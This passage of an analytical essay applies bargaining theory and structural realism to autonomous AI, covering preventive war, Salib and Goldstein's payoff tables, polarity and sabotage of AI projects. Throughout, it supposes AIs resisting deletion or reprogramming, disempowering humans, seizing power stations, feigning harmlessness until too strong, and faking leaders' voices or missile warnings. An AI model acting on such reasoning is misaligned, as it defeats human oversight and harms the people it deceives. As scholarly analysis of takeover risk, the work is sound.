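
0.8 × 900 − 10 = 710

It will therefore accept no less than 710 of the remaining 900, which leaves at most 190 for humans. Even if the AI lets them have everything this year, the best peace they can get is worth:

100 + 190 = 290

In Fearon's version, the rising side sets the terms, so humans would get only 170 of the later resources and peace would be worth 270 to them. In either version, humans do far better by attacking immediately.

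The AI loses by this too, since a war now is worth only 390 to it. It would rather promise humans 600 in all and keep 400 for itself. But to keep the promise, it would have to go on accepting 400 in later years when it could get 710 by fighting, and no authority could hold it to its word. Fearon stresses that such a war needs no misunderstanding. Humans attack because they can foresee how bad the later peace will be, not because they expect the AI to attack them later.

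A much smaller shift could also lead to war. With the same stakes, attacking is better for humans if the AI's later chance of victory will exceed about 47%. If it rises only to 45%, peace can be worth as much as 605, and humans have no reason to attack. The threshold is close to 40% because the later years are worth much more than the present one.

States have faced this problem among themselves. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He thinks AI would be worse because the change would be faster. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AIs that helped design their successors might speed up progress. He notes that, according to later work by Fearon, gradual shifts may let rational opponents keep adjusting their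 terms, so sudden jumps are probably the most dangerous.

He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. In the example, a cap that held the AI's chance to 45% would make peace possible. But a cap on an autonomous AI would depend on another promise that nobody could enforce. Governments could instead try to slow its growth by cutting off its supply of chips, as long as it could not yet make its own. If the embargo worked, the AI would become the declining power, and it would have the same reason to attack at once that humans had before.

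Some bargains would shift the balance of power. An agreement to let the AI improve itself would make it stronger, and an agreement to install an off-switch would make it weaker, so it is hard to find a compromise on either that leaves the balance unchanged. Payments have a similar drawback, because if wealth brings power, each payment makes the recipient more dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him in peace.

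States might find it unusually hard to make concessions to an AI safely, because the processors it wanted for proving theorems could also direct its drones. They can sometimes avoid this danger by making small transfers in exchange for short periods of peace, provided that the recipient's power grows smoothly with its wealth and it can keep its promises for a short time. This arrangement would be riskier with an AI if one more shipment of chips could give it a wholly new ability.

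### Wars without cities or borders to spare

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war would go. He assigns payoffs to a choice between limited and total war. If both sides keep the war limited, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so both limited war and total war are stable once both sides expect them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

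Each side's expectations may depend on focal points, an idea Goldstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who will win a prize if they all silently choose the same number greater than zero tend to choose 1, because it stands out. In war, shorelines, national borders and the difference between nuclear and other weapons stand out in much the same way. Such limits work best when both sides can break them. In 1962, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara argued for striking an enemy's forces and sparing its cities, which would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American ones.

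An AI may have no equivalent of civilians for a government to spare, since any of its copies might be able to fight. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill the government's own people. A ban on germ weapons would protect only the humans. Goldstein fears that without symmetry between the two sides, a war could escalate to total war even if neither wanted it to.

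An AI with three data centres and two power plants would have places it wanted to keep. Goldstein revives a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which the two sides would publish "price lists" for attacks. Each human city might be matched with one cluster of the AI's computers, so that a side that destroyed one would lose the other. This would restrain the AI less if it had backups elsewhere.

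Fearon doubts that a small number of states would have much trouble with a stag hunt, since two sides that both prefer the same outcome could talk. A government and an AI could talk too, but Baliga and Sjöström show why talking might not be enough. If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers to attack regardless, the most nervous will attack to be safe. This gives slightly less nervous opponents a reason to attack too, and so on. Talking helps in some of these situations but not all.

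The lack of focal points might also make the first bargain easier to reach, which partly counts against Goldstein. Suppose both sides foresee a total war, in which each would lose 40 instead of 10. The AI's value for war falls from 30 to 0, and the government's falls from 50 to 20. They can now agree on any share for the AI between 0 and 80, instead of between 30 and 50. Wars without limits would be more terrible but might start less often, as many people have said of nuclear war.

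Surprise attacks could remove this advantage. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first, but only a 20% chance if the government does. If war costs each side 10, the AI will hold back only for a share of at least 60 and the government only for at least 70. These add up to more than 100, so no deal can satisfy both. With costs of 40, they need only 30 and 40, and a deal is possible again. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to cause war. He points out that Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. A new AI would have no such record of peace to reassure anyone.

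### How much the AI's make-up matters

Goldstein places his analysis in the realist tradition. He says it would cover a single superintelligence, a swarm of identical agents, or a government of AIs that differed from one another, because what the agents are like will "matter less than the structures of the game they are playing". Yet most of his case for expecting war rests on what AIs are like, namely that they think in unfamiliar ways, can improve suddenly, and have no civilians.

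The two claims are compatible up to a point. The same bargaining model could apply to states and AIs, and an AI's make-up could still change the odds, the costs, and how much each side knows, just as the same law of buoyancy covers a cork that floats and a stone that sinks. Waltz could accept most of this by treating fast growth and hidden strength as facts about capabilities.

He would have more trouble with the rest. Fearon adopts a strict definition of rationality, under which two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If humans and AIs disagree because they reason differently, or because humans refuse to take AIs seriously, the cause lies in the agents. These parts of Goldstein's argument are hard to reconcile with his stated assumption that both sides will by and large act rationally.

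Focal points depend on how alike the two opponents are. Two AIs at war might easily agree to spare each other's power plants, just as two states might spare each other's cities. Waltz leaves the likeness of states out of his description of structure. If Goldstein is right, that likeness has always helped states limit their wars, but its effects would become visible only when something unlike them entered the system.

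Goldstein's remedies would make an AI much more like a state. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could concentrate on its borders. He wants a clear division between civilian and military AIs, and thinks physical bodies might help too. He also proposes a democratic AI state, because democracies have very rarely fought one another. Alternatively, existing states could grant AIs political and legal rights and encourage them to identify with those states, and the AIs would then not become a separate power.

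Greater likeness between an AI and states would not necessarily bring peace. European states had cities, borders and civilians in 1939, and they still fought a total war. The English East India Company got on better with Indian rulers when it mainly wanted trade than after it began to want their land. An AI with territory would have something to lose, but it could also get into border disputes with states.

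It is also unclear how well these causes would explain any one conflict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. So even if states could not measure an AI's strength and that strength was growing fast, the AI might never fight anyone.

### Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma

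In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a way to make peace worthwhile. They begin with AIs that are still the property of companies. A company whose AI has unwanted goals will want to replace or reprogram it, and the law will support the company. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and to make sure that humans can never try again. In Salib and Goldstein's analysis, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

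| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Humans and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them.

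Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed without their consent. Humans could still make them work. If obedient AIs now get 1,500 and humans get 3,500 from exploiting them, the arrangement is stable, because the AIs would get only 1,000 from mutual attack and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. Oddly, if humans became kinder and stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

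The arrangement is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs the 1,000 needed to secure their obedience and still keep more than 3,000. And since humans give something up by granting these rights, AIs would have reason to expect humans to revoke them.

#### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein favor letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. A contract not to destroy the other side would be worthless, since the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. But smaller contracts could benefit both sides. For example, humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. After enough such bargains, each side would have more to gain from future trade than from destroying its partner.

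With the figures in the table, trade would make mutual peace stable only if it raised the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000 for each side. If nothing else changed, mutual attack would also remain stable, because a side that expected an attack would still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which humans and AIs would still need some reason to expect peace from each other.

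If a surprise attack could destroy either side, states and an AI could not rely on the threat of retaliation, which often sustains cooperation when people deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can punish a betrayal that kills him. Salib and Goldstein's proposal avoids this problem only if the attacker itself would be worse off without the trade.

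Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs they chose, and that the initial situation between humans and AIs might not be a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström deny that Hobbes saw the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. In their reading, most people in it would choose peace if they could be sure that others would too, and they fight because they cannot tell the few wicked people from the rest. If humans and AIs were in this position, reassurance could prevent some of the conflict that Salib and Goldstein expect trade to prevent.

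Another difficulty is that humans do not act as one player. As Salib and Goldstein point out, a company gets the benefit of shutting down an unwanted AI, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. A company could therefore have good reason to carry out a shutdown that is terrible for humanity.

For structural realism, the most important point is that contract rights need courts. An AI that sued a customer would rely on a government's courts and have to obey them if it lost, so it would be in a hierarchy, as a corporation is. The proposal could give an AI less reason to leave that hierarchy, but it does not describe relations between states and an AI that has already left.

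States trade without any court above them, and an autonomous AI could do so too. Waltz would expect each side to limit trade to what it could survive losing, so the prospect of losing that trade might not outweigh the gains from attacking. The AI could also spend its earnings on chips, in which case its partners would be strengthening a potential attacker, as Ethelred did when he paid tribute to the Vikings. Salib and Goldstein think that, where the contract and property rights they propose for AIs had any effect, the incentive to keep the peace would generally outweigh the danger of enriching AIs.

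### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein apply their model only to AIs of moderate power. Humans can switch off a weak AI, and an extremely strong one might have nothing to fear from them. Goldstein similarly excludes AIs that are much stronger than humans. People who step on an ant-hill do not bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing in the conflict.

Fearon's model still allows a peaceful bargain in such a case, but the bargain might not leave humans enough to live on. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war over goods worth 100, and the war would cost it 0.5, it will accept no less than 98.5. Humans can then get at most 1.5. They would accept that or even less, since a war that cost them 10 would be worse for them than getting nothing.

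Salib and Goldstein hope that trade would protect people for a long time even after AIs could do every job better. An AI might earn 1,000 an hour designing drugs and need one hour to check its cooling pumps. A technician who charges 20 an hour might need ten hours for the same job. The AI would still gain 800 by paying the technician 200 and spending its own hour on drug design.

But the technician's town also uses electricity. If the AI could earn more with the town's electricity than it saved by employing the people there, it would benefit from taking the power station, unless its losses in the fighting outweighed the gain. A state that conquers a small country usually has to govern the inhabitants afterwards, and their resistance can make the conquest not worthwhile. An AI that wanted only the power station would not need to govern anyone.

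## What an AI's entry would do to the structure of the system

An AI that seized a town's power station would worry other governments as well as the one that lost it. Bargaining models usually have two sides, whereas Waltz's theory concerns the whole set of units. In his theory, the structure of that set can change in two ways. A shift in capabilities can change the number of great powers, or hierarchy can replace anarchy among the units.

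Waltz thinks both changes are rare. In Ruggie's summary of his view, a system of several great powers lasted three centuries, even as some powers dropped out and others replaced them. In 1979 Waltz called the two-power system that followed "robust". He could see only a united Europe with military power to match ending it, and he did not expect one. The two-power system ended when the Soviet Union broke up. Hierarchy has never replaced anarchy in the modern state system. Ruggie adds a third kind of change, in the principle that separates units from one another, and uses it to explain the shift from medieval lordships to modern states.

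### A third pole

Suppose five states hold 40, 35, 10, 8 and 7 points of capability, 100 in total, and a pole is any unit with at least half as much as the strongest. The strongest state has 40, so a pole needs at least 20, and only the two strongest states qualify. An AI then appears with about 33 points, or 25% of the new total. The strongest state now has 30% of the total, so a pole needs at least 15%, and the AI becomes the third pole. The table shows what happens when the AI is weaker or stronger than this.

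| AI's share | Two strongest states | All five states | A pole needs | Poles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 36% and 31.5% | 90% | 18% | Both states |
| 25% | 30% and 26.3% | 75% | 15% | Both states and the AI |
| 43% | 22.8% and 20% | 57% | 21.5% | The AI and the strongest state |
| 47% | 21.2% and 18.6% | 53% | 23.5% | The AI |
| 60% | 16% and 14% | 40% | 30% | The AI |

The AI becomes a pole once it holds about 17% of the total. After it overtakes the strongest state, its growth raises the standard that others must meet to count as poles. The second state stops being a pole when the AI's share passes 41%, and the strongest state does when that share passes 44%, though neither has lost anything it owned.

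These figures assume that the AI's resources are new. If it had taken 25 units from the strongest state instead, that state would keep 15, and the only poles would be the AI and the second state. Waltz would count two great powers both before and after, so he would see one replacing another with no change in the structure.

Waltz worries most about a system with three great powers. Ruggie notes that Waltz considers three less stable than four, and perhaps so unstable that the system inevitably ends up with two, because two of the powers can easily unite against the third and divide what it has. In the example, any two of the three poles hold more than half of the total. Even the weakest pair, the AI and the second state, hold just over 51%, so the remaining pole could not save itself by winning over all the small states.

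In a system of two states and an AI, the states might join against the AI more often than chance would suggest. Medieval kings preferred dealing with one another to dealing with the Hanseatic League, and two governments might likewise trust each other more easily than they would trust a machine. But they might gain less from defeating an AI than from defeating a state, because a defeated state leaves land and factories, while an AI could wreck its own machines before the victors reached them. The AI could also offer to help the weaker state against the stronger. If that state accepted, there would be two opposing sides but still three poles, because Waltz treats alliances as something units do, not as part of the structure.

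The number of poles depends on how strong a state must be to count as one. According to a Cato Institute analysis, scholars have counted Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. If a pole needed only a quarter of the leader's strength, the original five states would include three poles, since the third state has exactly 10 units. The AI with 25% would be a fourth, and Waltz would have to call its arrival an improvement. Under the stricter rule, he would have to call the same AI in the same world a danger. It would be unwise to rely much on either forecast without knowing more about what the powers could do to one another.

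An AI's strength is also hard to express as a single number. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz ranks states by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. An AI with no people would score nothing for population. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect population to matter less in future because a large collection of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce. A nation's power, they argue, may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI systems are. Population presumably matters to Waltz mainly because people work and fight. If machines could do both, there would be little reason to rank an AI lower for having no people.

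### When balancing stops working

An AI with 60% of all capabilities outweighs the five states combined, so even an alliance of all five could not match it. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, calls a system unipolar only if a counterbalance is impossible. By this definition, the AI with 47% would not make the system unipolar because the states together have 53%, even though no state in the table is still a pole.

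In practice, states would need more than a bare majority. If an alliance of all five wasted a quarter of its strength through poor coordination, the AI could match it with about 43% of the total. A single defection could matter even more, and the AI might find it easier to win over one government than to defeat five armies. If the AI had 40% and the states had 60%, the second strongest state changing sides would give the AI's side 61%.

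The AI's growth rate would determine how long governments had to organize. Suppose the states' combined capability stays at 100 units while the AI starts with 5 and doubles every six months. After a year it reaches 20 units and becomes a pole. About fourteen months later, it matches all the states together. If it doubled only every five years, going from 20 units to 100 would take more than eleven years. Waltz never had to specify how quickly states balance, because the great powers he studied took decades to rise.

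Wohlforth was writing about the United States, which had no equal after the Soviet collapse. He argued that American predominance was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was an American failure to stay involved abroad. The conventional view was that such a lopsided system would be prone to conflict and could not last. *Unrest Assured*, an article on the same dispute, reports that Waltz expected new great powers to restore the balance.

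*Unrest Assured* avoids the word "stability" because writers have used it for both durability and peace, which are different things. Waltz conflated them in a 1964 essay and later admitted the mistake. An AI's predominance could well be durable, since nobody would be strong enough to end it. Whether it would also be peaceful depends on what the AI wanted. The other great powers of the 1990s could live with American predominance partly because the United States was not trying to take resources they needed, such as electricity, as an AI might.

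States may also balance without succeeding. *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* argues that those who saw no balancing against the United States were looking for new great powers and military alliances. Lesser powers can instead engage in "leash-slipping", building up enough strength to act independently of the leader, and this might eventually end its predominance too. Under a dominant AI, a government might return to paper files and hand-operated switches in its power stations. It would be no closer to defeating the AI, but the AI would find it harder to give that government orders.

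#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make shares of capability a poor guide to who can defeat whom. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with enormous economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once or intercept whatever survived, and it could not rehearse either operation under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its warheads.

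Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident, because they think an AI might find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher on land, or design a defence that stops all incoming missiles. Fearon's point about rehearsal applies to each of these, because an attacker who was wrong about two submarines could lose several cities. If he is right, a few well-hidden missiles could let the smallest state in the example hold off a rival with 60% of all capabilities.

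However, Fearon is considering states that use AI, and those states have cities to lose. An autonomous AI would have data centres, power plants and perhaps a chip factory. If it depended on a few of these, a government with nuclear weapons could deter it in much the same way. If it could rebuild from hidden copies, or if it expected to achieve its only goal within a week, the threat might do little to deter it.

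### Dominance without authority

Being impossible to balance does not make a power a government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of what it governs. A world government or an AI could be a singleton.

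The United States was the only pole in the 1990s and 2000s, but it was far from governing other states. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops enter Iraq through Turkish territory, and the invasion went ahead without that route. The system was still anarchic, and Turkey made its own decision.

Bostrom defines a singleton by what it can control, whereas Waltz defines hierarchy by who is entitled to command. Suppose an AI could destroy any rival AI and any weapon that threatened it, but ignored everything else governments did. It would not intervene if India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir. Neither country could rely on it for protection, so both would still have to practise self-help. This AI would have the first of Bostrom's powers without the second, and the system would be anarchic and unipolar.

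If the AI also ruled on border disputes, punished attackers and collected taxes to pay for doing so, states would no longer need armies to protect themselves from one another. They might still obey only out of fear, without accepting that the AI had a right to command them. Conquered provinces have often been in the same position, and few people would describe their relations with the conqueror as international politics. It therefore seems reasonable to say that anarchy ends once an authority reliably commands and protects its subjects, whether or not they accept its right to do so.

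#### Why Waltz expected balancing to prevent it

Waltz compares a bid for supremacy with an election. Rivals may at first combine against the leading candidate. But once the leader seems likely to win, politicians bandwagon, or rush to join the winning side, because they may get something for it and losers are not normally harmed. This helps the country finish choosing a government. Ruggie explains that Waltz expects the opposite order under anarchy. Weaker states may join a rising power while it is still far from dominating everyone, but they turn against it when it looks as though it might succeed, because they could lose their independence if it won. This balancing prevents a world government from forming.

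This depends on states seeing the danger while they can still act. An AI could gain power too quickly for them to respond, or persuade them that it was harmless until it was too strong to stop. Governments might also help it rise through what Waltz calls the "tyranny of small decisions". Suppose each of the five governments can sell the AI a shipment of chips for a profit of 3, and each shipment makes the AI slightly more dangerous, which is a loss of 1 for every government. A government that sells gains 3 and loses 1 from its own sale, so it is better off selling whatever the others do. If all five sell, each gains 3 and loses 5. Every government would prefer that none of them had sold, but no authority can make them stop.

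Governments might also try to create a ruler on purpose, for instance to prevent nuclear war. Waltz doubts this could work. As Ruggie summarizes his argument, a central agency would need the means to control and protect states, and could get them only from the states. The more power they gave it, the harder they would fight to control it, so they would end up balancing against one another inside the agency instead of outside it.

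The first part of this argument would not apply to an autonomous AI. It could earn money, build drones and generate electricity without any government giving it an army, so its rise would not require states' consent. Waltz could assume that all significant military power came from states because, in his experience, it did. The second part would also change, since by definition no government could control an autonomous AI. States would have to choose between destroying it and living with it. They might find it easier to unite against a common ruler than to live under one, which would favour Waltz's prediction, but only if they were still strong enough to win.

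### Sabotage before an AI becomes dominant

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act well before anyone achieves dominance. They start from premises much like Waltz's. A state's bid for dominance through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the state succeeds, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so complete that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.

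Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could secretly spoil a model's training or bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it from ending in war, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

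Sabotage has an advantage over ordinary balancing, because a state can do it without being as strong as its target. The state with 7 units might be able to ruin a project belonging to the state with 40. If it did so every time, the distribution of capabilities would stay roughly the same, and no arms race would be necessary. But governments do not always carry out such plans. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

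*Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI mainly as an instrument of states, and lists AI that escapes human control as a separate threat alongside rival states and terrorists. Its proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, works through governments, which can cancel a project if they fear their rivals enough. Cancellation is the easiest concession for states to ask for, but an AI that was already independent could not offer it in return for being left alone, because it would have to shut itself down. States could still attack its machines and perhaps deter it from building more.

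Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar assumptions to argue against racing to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival that believed in such an advantage would have good reason to attack before the AI was finished, unless it didn't know about the project or thought it could win the race itself.

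At this point AI also becomes an actor in their argument. An AI that could defeat the superpowers' armed forces could presumably defeat those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's survival. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. This is a stag hunt, like Goldstein's choice between limited and total war. Checks on each side's AI projects could help both to hold back. A defensive realist can accept this without supposing that governments care about anything beyond their own survival.

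Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* applies Mearsheimer's offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Tinnirello thinks AI will very likely play a part in war, and he also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might decide humans are no longer of use or interest to it. AI is an instrument in the first case and an actor in the second. He cites Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. Under anarchy, no authority could hold a government to that principle, and a government that accepted Mearsheimer's reasoning would have a strong motive to break it, because AI might overcome the oceans that have prevented global domination.

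Offensive realism applies less well to an AI that loses interest in humans. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers pursue hegemony because they fear what others may do to them. An AI that no longer needed to think about humans would have nothing to fear from them, so the theory might no longer explain its conduct.

Governments may also act on a mistaken idea of what an AI can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes the strategic reality from leaders' beliefs about it. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, the belief that a rival's AI was about to might provoke an attack. Mueller groups the ways a state can avert such attacks into three kinds: protecting its AI projects by hardening or hiding them, threatening to retaliate, and offering its rivals reassurance and rewards. An autonomous AI could try all three on its own behalf, but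 each would have drawbacks. Hiding its machines would make it less reassuring, and after a secret attack it might retaliate against the wrong government, giving that state a reason to join its enemies.

Work that treats AI as an actor from the start often leaves out rivalry among states. Salib and Goldstein's 2026 paper, for example, puts all humans on one side and the AIs on the other. Such a model can't include a government that arms an AI to use it against a neighbour, though in a system with three poles that might be the most dangerous government.

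### One AI inside many states

Counting poles would miss the importance of an AI whose power came from the work it did. Suppose thirty governments rely on the same AI for missile warning, because its warnings come earlier and cost less, and scrap their own warning systems. The AI has 2% of the world's capabilities, far too little to be a pole. Yet it could withhold warning of an attack from a government, or tell each of two enemies that the other was about to strike. The governments would still be under anarchy, but they would have given up a task that Waltz thinks self-help forces on every state.

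Waltz would expect states to refuse the offer, and he would worry if they accepted. According to Ruggie, Waltz holds that close interdependence increases contact and so raises the prospect of occasional conflict, and that it hastens war if it grows faster than central control. Ruggie doubts that history supports this. The prediction seems more plausible when states all depend on one supplier that nobody can command, because every government would want to be sure that its enemies could not win that supplier over.

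A powerful AI could also contradict Waltz's expectation that states depend less on one another when there are fewer great powers. He reasons that the remaining powers will be larger, and that larger countries do more of their business at home. An AI could be the largest power and do hardly any business at home, because it might buy its chips and repairs from others and sell them nearly everything it produced.

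In *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993), Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little revised Waltz's theory by restoring functional differentiation to its description of international structure. In their version, the units in an anarchy can perform different functions. The AI that runs the warning systems could therefore change the structure even if the number of poles stayed the same and nobody ruled the world. Waltz would have to treat the same event as either a fact about the units or a sign that his theory no longer applied.

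They also add the idea of interaction capacity, which is how well transport, communications and shared institutions enable the units of a system to deal with one another. They treat it as a property of the whole system, but separate from its structure. The Aztec and Ottoman empires were both powerful in 1500, but neither could balance against the other because they had no means of contact. An AI could increase interaction capacity, for instance by translating and checking a treaty in minutes. An AI could also reduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions to hide what a state intends or can do.

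The two strongest states, with 56% of all capabilities between them, could combine to defeat an AI with 25%. The AI would therefore have good reason to build a system that imitates each president's voice. If the imitations were good enough that neither president trusted a call from the other, the alliance might never form. Balancing would then be much harder, even though the distribution of capabilities had not changed.

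An AI that operated inside states would also make the distribution of capabilities difficult to measure. Suppose all its machines are in the strongest state. If they count as the AI's, the strongest state has 30% of the total, the second 26.3% and the AI 25%, which makes three poles, the arrangement Waltz considers least stable. If they count as the host's, the host has 55%. A pole then needs 27.5%, half the host's share, and the second state falls just short. That leaves one pole, the arrangement Wohlforth considers peaceful and durable.

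Asking who controls the machines may not settle this, since perhaps nobody fully does. The host government can cut off the electricity, while the AI decides what the processors work on. Neither can use the machines in a war without the other's consent. Their authority over the machines would overlap, much as authority over a medieval fief did.

A few states sharing authority with an AI would not change the principle that divides the system into units. States have long accepted foreign military bases on their soil and remained sovereign. The principle would change only if most governments came to share authority over what happened inside their borders, with the AI or with one another, and regarded this as normal. That could happen without a war. Thirty governments could each sign a sensible-looking contract for missile warnings, then another for air traffic and another for the power grid.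 After some years, a general could not judge his own country's strength without finding out whose orders its machines would follow.
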